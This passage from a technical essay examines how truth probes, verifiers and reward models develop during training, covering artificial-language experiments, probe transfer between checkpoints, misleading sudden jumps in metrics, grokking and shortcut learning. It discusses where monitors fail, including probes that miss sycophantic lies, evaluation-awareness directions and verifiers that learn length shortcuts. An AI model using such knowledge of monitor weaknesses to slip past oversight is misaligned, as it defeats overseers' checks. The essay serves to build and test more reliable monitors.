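which is the binary entropy of ρ, in bits. The saving is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, and about 0.01 bits at ρ = 0.999.

At ρ = 0.99, only one sequence in a hundred is false, but these sequences provide most of the incentive. Knowing that the first fact is false saves 6.6 bits, while knowing that it is true saves only 0.014, so the false sequences account for about four fifths of the average saving.

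### How a match becomes a direction

The simplest model in the study is a one-layer transformer that averages the contributions of the tokens so far. Training gives its weight matrix W a regular structure. Write e for a token's vector on the input side and u for its vector on the output side, and let s(y) be the subject whose correct attribute is y. Then

W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_s(y) − β₂ u_y,

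where all four coefficients are positive. The subject contributes its stored attribute and subtracts itself. The attribute contributes the subject it belongs to and also subtracts itself. Together they give

ζ(x, y) = −α₁ e_x + α₂ e_s(y) + β₁ u_g(x) − β₂ u_y.

If y is the correct attribute, then s(y) is x and g(x) is y. The two e terms now lie along the same line with opposite signs, as do the two u terms, so they partly or wholly cancel. If y is wrong, the four terms point in four different directions and nothing cancels. For any wrong y, therefore,

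‖ζ(x, g(x))‖² = ‖ζ(x, y)‖² − 2α₁α₂ − 2β₁β₂.

A true statement produces a shorter vector than a false one, but a linear probe cannot yet use this difference. Suppose the true statements are France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo, and the false ones are France–Tokyo and Japan–Paris. Each vector is the sum of a subject part and an attribute part, so the two true vectors have the same total as the two false ones. A linear probe scores each vector with a weighted sum of its entries, so the true and false statements get the same average score, and no threshold can put both true statements on one side and both false ones on the other.

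Normalisation, which rescales every vector to the same length, removes this obstacle. Suppose all four coefficients are 1. At the token y, the full vector consists of half of ζ plus two fixed components of length 1, one for the token and one for its position. Its squared length is 2 if the fact is true and 3 if it is false. Dividing by the length changes the position component from 1 in both cases to 0.71 for true facts and 0.58 for false ones. A probe that reads only this component, with a threshold of 0.65, separates true facts from false ones perfectly.

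The same rescaling improves the model's predictions, so training reinforces it. If the first fact was true, the vector contains less that interferes with the stored answer when the model predicts y', and normalisation magnifies what remains. The model is therefore more confident after a true fact than after a false one.

### Memorisation first, then truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer model, including its attention and token vectors, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ = 0.99. Throughout training, they fitted logistic-regression probes to the activations, using equal numbers of true and false sequences, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

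The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, after which it predicted the correct attribute on more than 99% of true sequences. After a false fact, it predicted the stored attribute just as confidently but was nearly always wrong. The probe's AUROC rose abruptly only after about 7,500 batches of 128 sequences, or roughly a million examples, fewer than 10,000 of them false. At about the same time, the model's confidence in the stored attribute after false facts began to fall. The delay resembles grokking, in which a model starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

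A probe at the wrong layer or token could miss a truth signal that the model already uses. Probes placed before the normalisation step did no better than always guessing the majority class. The signal was much stronger at the second subject, x', than at the first attribute, y. In four of five runs with three layers, the model worked out the truth of the first fact at y and then copied the result to x'.

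Raising ρ delays the signal but does not prevent it, even at 0.999. The delay fits the shrinking incentive, but the incentive can't be the whole explanation, because the simplest model still learns to separate true from false at ρ = 1, where every sequence is true and H(ρ) is zero. Ravfogel and colleagues prove for a simplified version that the cancelling structure arises just from learning to predict correct attributes.

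The fully trained model, by contrast, developed no separation at ρ = 1. Its attention is trainable, and when every sequence is true, the first fact only adds noise to the prediction of the second. The model quickly learned to attend to x' alone, so x and y were never combined in one vector and could not cancel. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this does not explain why the signal appears when ρ is below 1 and attention is trainable. They also have no theory that predicts the length of the delay.

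### From artificial facts to pretrained models

The two phases also appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on natural-language facts from the CounterFact dataset, one relation at a time. In a one-layer model, however, the probe's accuracy rose early, dipped, and rose again, so the improvement at the first good checkpoint did not last.

In all these experiments, the two facts in a sequence were always both true or both false. The link was much weaker in a corpus of 2,913 news articles, where annotators marked about 2% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions in the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. The corpus is only indirect evidence that false statements cluster, because its labels record whether an event happened rather than whether the article was accurate. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would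 contain a "false" event.

Tests on Llama-3-8B give more direct support. The model's probability for the correct ending of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe on its middle and later layers separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues then shifted the model's activations in the direction from the average activation for false sentences to the average for true ones. This tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences, which suggests that the direction affects what the model predicts.

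To see when the signal appears in a large model, they used the published checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Each input joined four statements. The first three were either all true or all false, and the probe's task was to classify them as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
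| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.82 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The truth signal grows gradually here, while the model is still learning facts. An untrained network has no truth signal and should score about 0.5, but the score at step 0 is 0.38. This suggests that the estimates can be off by about 0.1, so small differences between checkpoints are not good evidence of a real change.

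Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that the curve is gradual because training keeps exposing a large model to new facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes how recall of facts can also develop late, with a plateau followed by a transition whose timing depends more on how the training data are distributed than on model size. If different groups of facts go through such transitions at different times, the average over all of them could rise smoothly even if each group's signal appeared suddenly. The Pythia measurements don't separate groups of facts, so they cannot confirm this.

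They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up over many layers. The cancelling mechanism shows one way that predicting text can produce a truth signal, but how large models produce one is still an open question.

### What the model treats as true

In the artificial language, the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows its subject. If the generator had paired France with Rome in 99% of sequences, the same mechanism would have classed "Rome" as true and "Paris" as false. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a controlled test of a related case, in which the training text contained mutually consistent falsehoods and the training objective did not filter them out. A truth probe may therefore classify misconceptions that are common in the training text as true, and testing it on capital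 cities would not reveal this.

A probe can also pick up something narrower than truth. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, fitted probes to simple statements linking cities and countries and applied them to negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Japan". In the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, the probes mostly got the negated statements backwards, with AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16 (converted from his measure of sensitivity). The probes tracked whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". When Laubrock repeated the procedure after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, the AUROCs were about 0.69 and 0.98.

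The base models represented the truth of the negated statements, since probes fitted directly to such statements separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly. But when asked whether the statements were true, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, and their answers had AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.27. Fine-tuning raised both AUROCs to 0.99 or more. A probe may therefore work well at a checkpoint where a monitor that asks the model for a verdict does not.

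In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models contain many truth directions, some general and some specific to a domain. Their probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts and logic, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. This failure is a serious gap for any probe meant to detect deception.

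### Recognising a fact before producing it

A model that can tell true from false in general still has to learn each new fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compared how soon models can verify a new fact and produce it. They invented 150 facts in areas such as medicine and politics, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then fine-tuned eight models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on the resulting 1,500 sentences. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

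The training data contained only statements, no questions. After each pass through the data, Davidson and colleagues asked the models to name the cure (generation) and to judge whether a proposed cure was right (verification). They scored verification by balanced accuracy and phrased each verification question both as "is this correct?" and as "is this incorrect?" to offset any tendency to agree.

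All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. At some points in training, verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, and faster in larger models, but Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, kept a gap throughout. These changes could not be detected from the training loss, which could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed.

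The loss was just as poor a guide to forgetting. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and then levelled off. The loss on the original sentences rose as generation failed and kept rising even after verification had stabilised.

It is less clear how much verification is involved here. The wrong cases that Davidson and colleagues describe pair an invented answer with a real subject, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model could reject that pairing because of what it has learned about malaria, and accept the right one because the two odd names appeared together in training. Another of their experiments fits this reading. When they replaced a fact's answer in the training sentences, the models learned to produce the new answer but accepted both answers as correct. Davidson and colleagues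 attribute this to the lack of any training sentence stating that the old answer no longer held. Either way, a monitor built on such a model could approve outdated claims.

The fine-tuning also presented the facts in short, clear sentences, so the timing may differ when a model learns facts scattered through its original training text. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that Qwen-2 gave a conflicting result, showing no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. They suggest that those facts had appeared often enough in the model's training for generation to catch up. This is plausible, but testing it would require varying how often each fact appears.

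Their results for larger models are similar. GPT 5.4 gave the right final score for basketball games from around 2013 only half the time, but it accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the altered ones. It was much better at producing stock-market closing values, which get more coverage, and much worse at producing lottery numbers.

This order seems to contradict the result of Ravfogel and colleagues, whose model could recite its facts long before a probe could tell true from false. But the two studies started from very different models. Ravfogel and colleagues' model, trained on an artificial language, had to learn the general skill of comparing a stated fact with a stored one, which was of no use until it had stored some facts. The models that Davidson and colleagues used could already answer questions about whether something was correct, so they only had to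 learn the new facts. A model may therefore learn to make this comparison late, but then be able to apply it to a new fact before it can recall that fact unaided. Tracking both abilities on the same facts throughout one pretraining run would test this explanation.

### Fitting a probe to an early checkpoint

After 5,000 batches, the artificial-language model already knew nearly every fact, but its activations did not yet separate true from false. An engineer who fitted a probe then with logistic regression would still have gotten weights, but they would have been based on accidental differences between the probe's training examples. The engineer would have had no reason to expect those weights to match the signal that appeared later, and would have had to fit the probe again.

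A checkpoint at which the signal has only partly formed is harder to judge. A probe might separate true from false perfectly for half of the facts and give every statement about the other half the same middling score. A random true statement would then score above a random false one unless both concerned facts from the second half. That happens a quarter of the time and produces a tie, so the AUROC is 0.875, which looks good even though the probe is useless on half of the facts. Reporting AUROC separately for facts the model can and cannot produce would help, although Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that a model may recognise some of the facts it cannot produce.

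The shape of the signal may also change as the model's knowledge grows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a full linear probe with a single truth axis found without training. The gap between them was wider when the share of facts the model could not produce was larger. If the same holds within one training run, a single direction will work less well on an early checkpoint than on a late one.

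Once established, a truth direction can survive further training well. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025), the truth direction was highly similar in base models and their post-trained versions, whereas the direction for refusing requests was different. In *Social Priors* (2026), a truth direction fitted once to Qwen3-32B and then frozen reached AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 on new statements in 15 fine-tuned models. However, at a strict threshold allowing 1% false positives, it found only half of the positive cases in the median model.

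Other signals change more during post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined probe directions for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the directions found after post-training, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions from the later stages were almost identical to one another.

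How well a probe transfers also depends on where it reads. Laubrock tested a different task, telling human writing from AI writing, by moving probes between base models and their post-trained versions. The probes lost little performance when they read the tokens of the text itself. They lost much more at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, especially in the upper layers.

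All of these comparisons start from a finished base model. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) instead transfers probes between pretraining checkpoints of OLMo3-7B. The probes predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, which is related to judging truth but not the same. A small network that reads activations from every layer had an AUROC of 0.76 on the checkpoint it was fitted to, at 200,000 steps, and 0.75 on the last one. A probe that works by adjusting the model's own weights fell from 0.67 to 0.57 between the same checkpoints. Simple linear probes averaged only 0.58 even on the checkpoint they were fitted to.

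A probe's old threshold can stop working even when its AUROC is stable. Liu and colleagues also added random noise to a checkpoint's weights. The model's actual success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but the predicted rate fell only from 52% to 46%, while the AUROC of the probes stayed above 0.75. The probes could still rank questions by how likely the model was to get them right, but their scores had become far too high. Reusing a probe on a new checkpoint therefore requires fresh labelled cases to reset its threshold. Refitting the probe on those cases and comparing it with the old one can also show whether the direction has moved.

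## What a sudden jump shows and does not show

An engineer who sees a monitor's performance leap between two checkpoints might reason like this:

1. Performance on held-out cases rose abruptly.
2. An abrupt rise means that a new mechanism has formed inside the model.
3. The new mechanism computes correctness.
4. So the checkpoints saved after the rise are trustworthy.

Each step of the argument is sometimes true, which makes the argument tempting, but each can also fail even when all the earlier steps hold. Interpreting WorldPM's late drop in loss as an "epiphany", for example, means accepting the first two steps based on a training curve.

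### Steady progress under a strict test

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its scores for harmful requests follow the same distribution moved up by d. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. To hold the false-alarm rate at 1%, the engineer has to set the threshold at 2.33, which gives

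detection rate = Φ(d − 2.33).

For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09.

| Separation d | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The separation, d, grows by the same amount in each row. AUROC gains most at the start and barely changes between d = 2 and d = 3, while detection at 1% false alarms doubles over that interval. Detection rises fastest as d passes the threshold. A stricter limit on false alarms raises that threshold, so the apparent breakthrough comes later. A pass mark makes the jump look even sharper. If the monitor must catch half of the harmful requests at 1% false alarms, checkpoints fail until d reaches 2.33 and pass from then on.

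Detection did improve, which matters to anyone who needs an alarm. But nothing inside the classifier changed abruptly in this example, so the steep curve is not evidence of a new mechanism.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about "emergent" abilities, which seem to be missing from small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Suppose a task has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, so it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

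"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can produce sudden jumps in performance, using GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplication and addition. Rescoring the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong turned the jumps into smooth improvement. Small test sets had also made the jumps look sharper, because a model that gets one answer in 1,000 right will usually score zero on a 200-question test. With more questions, every model scored above chance.

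More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. That count would be weak evidence if these were simply the most popular measures. Rescoring is a better test, and it again supported the argument that the choice of measure can produce a jump. In the LaMDA family of models, jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that every jump is an artefact of the measure.

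### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps still appear when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance rose sharply once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, shifted together while the loss changed smoothly.

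A jump can also result from plotting the curve against the number of training steps. If the optimiser starts taking longer steps, the model learns more per step and the curve steepens. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tested this in a language model that abruptly learned syntax, and the jump remained when the curve was plotted against the distance the weights had travelled instead.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-evaluation of two sets of models, 1,186 in one and 4,569 in the other, on twelve benchmarks, none of which showed a sharp transition. However, pooling thousands of models would smooth out jumps that happen at a different size in each model family, so this result does not rule them out.

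A genuine jump can have little to do with judgment. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the final attention layer and output layer of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and retrained it on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times per mixture with different random starting values. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0%. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, one still near 0% and the other at 25% or more. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy.

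Guessing would score 25% because the questions have four options. The runs near 0% had failed to produce answers in the required format, and much of the jump came from learning that format. The same could happen to a verifier that writes out its verdict. On a balanced test set, its accuracy would jump from 0% to about 50% once it started ending its critiques with a readable "True" or "False", even if its verdicts were no better than guesses.

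### A mechanism that formed before the jump

For a few small networks, researchers understand the final mechanism well enough to work out when it formed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network showed grokking, generalising only after around 10,000 epochs.

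The finished network treats numbers as angles. Given a and b, its score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

over five frequencies k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would not be enough, because with k = 14 an answer that is too high by 8 still gets 0.998. With all five, weighted equally, that answer totals 1.4 and the right one totals 5. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

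This gave them two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before the visible jump. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies contribute to the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; restricted loss and test loss stay high |
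| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall; training loss and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Restricted loss keeps falling; test loss suddenly drops |

The network built the general method over some 8,000 epochs in which its accuracy hardly changed. The jump came during cleanup, when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers. A new mechanism had formed, but earlier than the jump suggests. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds a similar delay in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. In that model, leftover irrelevant features can keep test accuracy low even when the useful feature has almost reached its proper strength.

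Sometimes the jump does coincide with a change of method. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) describes a network learning to fill in missing entries of a matrix. Its loss dropped suddenly at about step 15,000. Before the drop, the network copied the entries it was given and put 0 for the missing ones, which the researchers confirmed by altering the input. By the end of training, it could fill in the missing entries accurately. The researchers needed experiments on the network to establish this change, because the loss curve alone could not show it.

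Progress measures are hard to use as a warning system. Researchers typically derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Nanda and colleagues had to work out the trained network's algorithm by hand, and their measures could not predict when the jump would come. More general measures can give false signals. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), an internal entropy measure fell below a threshold before transformers grokked, but also fell well below that threshold in a simpler kind of network that never grokked.

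It is also doubtful how much of this applies to real monitors. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed, and that researchers who produced it on other kinds of data did so by greatly increasing the network's starting weights. A jump in a reward model trained for a single epoch probably has another cause, since no example is repeated.

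### Better representations or a better readout

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to study what underlies a sudden jump without knowing the network's algorithm. It divides a network into an encoder, which turns each input into a vector, and a readout, the final linear layer, which turns that vector into an answer. Reward models have the same two parts.

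Their main measure of the encoder is its critical dimension. They project the vectors at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions and find the smallest number at which a linear boundary can still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower number means a more robust separation. They also fit a fresh linear probe to the vectors and compare its accuracy with the network's own. If the probe does much better, the encoder already contains information the readout is not using well.

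They applied this to three artificial tasks that produce grokking, including modular addition. In every case, the critical dimension fell before test accuracy rose sharply, while updates to the readout mainly favoured the training examples. The representation was therefore already improving during the plateau. Depending on the task and the network, between 5% and 50% of the total improvement on test data came before the jump began, so the gradual account fits some cases much better than others.

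Chou and colleagues also re-examined a well-known report of grokking on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The original training recipe multiplied the network's starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. During the plateau, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so training was making the representation worse while the readout was overfitting. Under a standard recipe, both problems disappeared along with the delayed jump, which is good evidence for their conclusion that the grokking was an artefact of the original recipe.

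An engineer could easily run the same comparison on a monitor by fitting a fresh probe to its final activations at checkpoints before and after a jump. If the probe was already accurate before the jump, that would suggest that mainly the readout had changed, while a probe that improved along with the monitor would suggest that the representation had improved. Neither result would show what the representation is about, since a probe can rely on a shortcut as easily as a monitor can.

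### An abrupt gain in the wrong rule

A network may suddenly learn a mechanism that is unrelated to correctness. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) gives an example with coloured digits, where colour correlated with the correct category in the training data. The network learned to use colour quickly at the start of training and came to rely on the digit's shape only later, so choosing a mechanism by the first steep rise would have selected a colour detector.

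Ordinary held-out data may not reveal the difference. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can't swim does bark" becomes "Does the dog that can't swim bark?" A cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first and produces "Can't the dog that swim does bark?" The two rules gave the same result on all the training questions.

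The models from all 50 random seeds reached 100% accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind. On sentences where the rules disagree, the result depended on which other sentences were in the training data. Without examples of clauses embedded in the middle of a sentence, no model learned the correct rule. With mixed data, the runs that stabilized ended at either 100% or 0%. A jump to perfect held-out accuracy would have looked the same in both groups.

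Even a mechanism that follows the right rule may work in only some of the cases it should handle. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained a transformer to combine two facts, such as who someone's wife is and when she was born. When it had fitted the training data, at around 14,000 steps, it got at most 9.2% of new combinations right. After about 50 times as much training, it got almost all of them right, and the researchers could identify the circuit responsible, in which the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers looked up the second.

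This is strong evidence that the network had learned to combine facts, but only those it had seen in combinations during training. For facts it had seen only individually, accuracy stayed at zero through 2 million training steps. The upper layers held copies only of facts that had appeared as the second step of some training example, and nothing in training rewarded storing the rest there. A monitor could similarly learn a sound way of checking solutions that works only for the theorems or code libraries it was trained on.

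Addition and grammar also have exact rules, so we can tell whether a network has found them, but human preference has no such rule. Suppose annotators choose the worse of two answers 25% of the time, usually because it is longer. A reward model that ranked quality perfectly would agree with them on 75% of pairs. One that had also learned their preference for longer answers could score higher, so a sudden rise from 75% to 80% would be a bad sign. Training a maths verifier is closer to these artificial tasks because a final answer is either right or wrong, but nobody has a short formula for judging every step of a proof.

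Even if the mechanism does compute correctness, the checkpoint may be unfit for its intended use. In the normal-distribution example, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 misses 63% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. Performance may also be unstable. In some of Qin and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the sentences that separate the two rules kept rising and falling between checkpoints, while ordinary held-out accuracy stayed steady.

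### The same training with another seed

A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so repeating a run with other seeds shows how much of a jump was due to chance. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 networks on modular addition. Some generalised thousands of epochs earlier than others, whereas 40 image classifiers all developed in much the same way. The difference came from the training set-up, not the tasks. Stabilising changes such as normalisation layers greatly shortened the delay in grokking and made it less sensitive to the seed, while removing such features from the image classifier made its runs develop differently from one another.

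Other studies found less variation in timing. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, repeated ten modular-arithmetic set-ups with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the jump's timing was typically 8% of the average, and at most 18%. This may be consistent with the spread across the 40 runs. If jumps come at around 10,000 epochs, a standard deviation of 8% is 800 epochs, and the fastest and slowest of 40 runs would typically be more than 3,000 epochs apart. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in text, emerged at consistent times across three seeds.

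The training data can affect when the jump happens far more than the seed does. In Kataria's experiments, doubling the share of examples used for training made the jump come about four times sooner, while doubling the network's width made it come only about 1.2 times sooner. An engineer who changes a monitor's data mixture therefore shouldn't expect the jump at the same step as before.

The random seed can also determine whether a jump happens at all. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As the networks grew, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one network per size would probably have seen a sudden jump at one size, even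 though some smaller networks could already do the task.

The same kind of split appeared on the question-forming task, where some seeds followed the correct rule and others the crude one. A few repeats may miss such a split. If one run in five learns the crude rule, three runs will all avoid it about half the time. However many runs succeed, they are evidence about the training recipe, so the deployed checkpoint still needs its own tests.

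### What to log

The most useful record is the monitor's raw score for every held-out case at every checkpoint. An engineer can later use these scores to calculate AUROC, detection at any false-alarm rate, and the separation between the two groups of scores. If detection jumped while the separation grew steadily, the jump came from the threshold. If the separation also jumped, the checkpoints on either side are worth examining, so the engineer should keep those too, especially since progress measures are usually developed only afterwards.

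Curves from different seeds should be plotted together but not averaged. If five runs each jump from an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.90, one every thousand steps, their average rises by only 0.07 at a time, which hides the jumps. The log should also record how many runs never improve. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) excludes such runs from its average delay but reports how many there were. Qin and colleagues measure instability within a run by total variation, the average absolute change in accuracy between consecutive checkpoints. Accuracy has to be measured on cases where the shortcut and the right rule disagree, and a low total variation shows only that the run has settled on some rule, which may be the wrong one.

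Error rates need to be reported separately for each class. Suppose a verifier is tested on 80 incorrect solutions and 20 correct ones. At one checkpoint it flags 32 of the incorrect solutions and 1 of the correct ones, for an accuracy of 51%. At the next it flags 64 and 7, and accuracy rises to 77%. The detection rate has risen from 40% to 80%, but the false-alarm rate has also risen, from 5% to 35%. If the scores follow the normal distributions described earlier, the separation has fallen from 1.39 to 1.23 and the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy jumped because the verifier now flags more solutions of both kinds, and most of the solutions in the test set are incorrect.

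## How shortcuts enter a monitor during training

Suppose an engineer trains a reward model on 1,000 pairs of maths answers. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct answer is longer in 950 of the pairs. A model that always picks the longer answer gets 95% of these pairs right. It also gets about 95% right on a held-out set drawn the same way, so the usual check for overfitting doesn't reveal the problem. Its accuracy falls to 5% on a set where the longer answer is correct in only 5% of pairs.

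A second model might check the reasoning instead and also be right 95% of the time, whatever the lengths. Both models reach their lowest average loss, 0.20, by giving the answer they prefer a lead of 2.94 points, so neither training loss nor validation loss is a reason to choose the second model over the first. A third model could add the two scores, which would lower the loss to 0.08 if the two rules make their mistakes independently.

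| What the model uses | Loss on similar data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy if length is irrelevant | Accuracy if the relation is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.20 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Reasoning | 0.20 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Both equally | 0.08 | 95% | 72.5% | 50% |

(Ties count half.) The third model has the lowest loss, although it depends on length as much as on reasoning.

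A model that checked the reasoning perfectly would do better still, but training may not produce one, because length is much easier to learn. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each pair pushes the model with a strength of 1 − sigmoid(lead), where the lead is the correct answer's score minus the incorrect one's. At the start every lead is zero, so the 1,000 pairs push towards checking the reasoning with a total strength of 500. Once the model has learned the length rule, each of the 950 ordinary pairs pushes with a strength of only 0.05, and each of the 50 exceptions with 0.95. The total falls to 95, and half of that comes from the exceptions, which a large model can memorise instead.

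### Equal scores, different rules

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The first two rows of the table are examples. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, where the misleading cue improves predictions on the training data, as in the third row. One skin-lesion classifier, for instance, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks were informative, but they would be missing if the classifier examined patients before a doctor did.

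Repeating the training helps show whether a monitor fails because it learned a cue that improves predictions or because its training was underspecified. Every run should pick up a cue that improves predictions and fail in the same way, whereas runs with underspecified training should fail in different ways.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports such differences among 100 copies of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The training runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out sentences. On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

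According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful of these models used syntax, while the others treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. But guessing would have scored 50% on the swapped sentences, so even the best run had only partly learned the right rule.

Accuracy on ordinary data may not help in picking a good training run. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, and the two accuracies were only weakly correlated. They also trained ten classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease. Two of these had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on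 a fifth. A threshold that suited both classifiers on the first four could therefore give them different false-alarm rates on the fifth.

Reward models vary in the same way. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained a language model five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 69.2% on held-out comparisons of helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs usually disagreed about which of 16 answers was best.

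Near-ties among the 16 could partly explain that disagreement, but they don't explain a second result as easily. When one reward model picked a best answer, models from the same pretraining run scored that answer higher than models from other runs did. The pretraining seed therefore influences which mistakes a reward model makes, even though pretraining uses no preference data.

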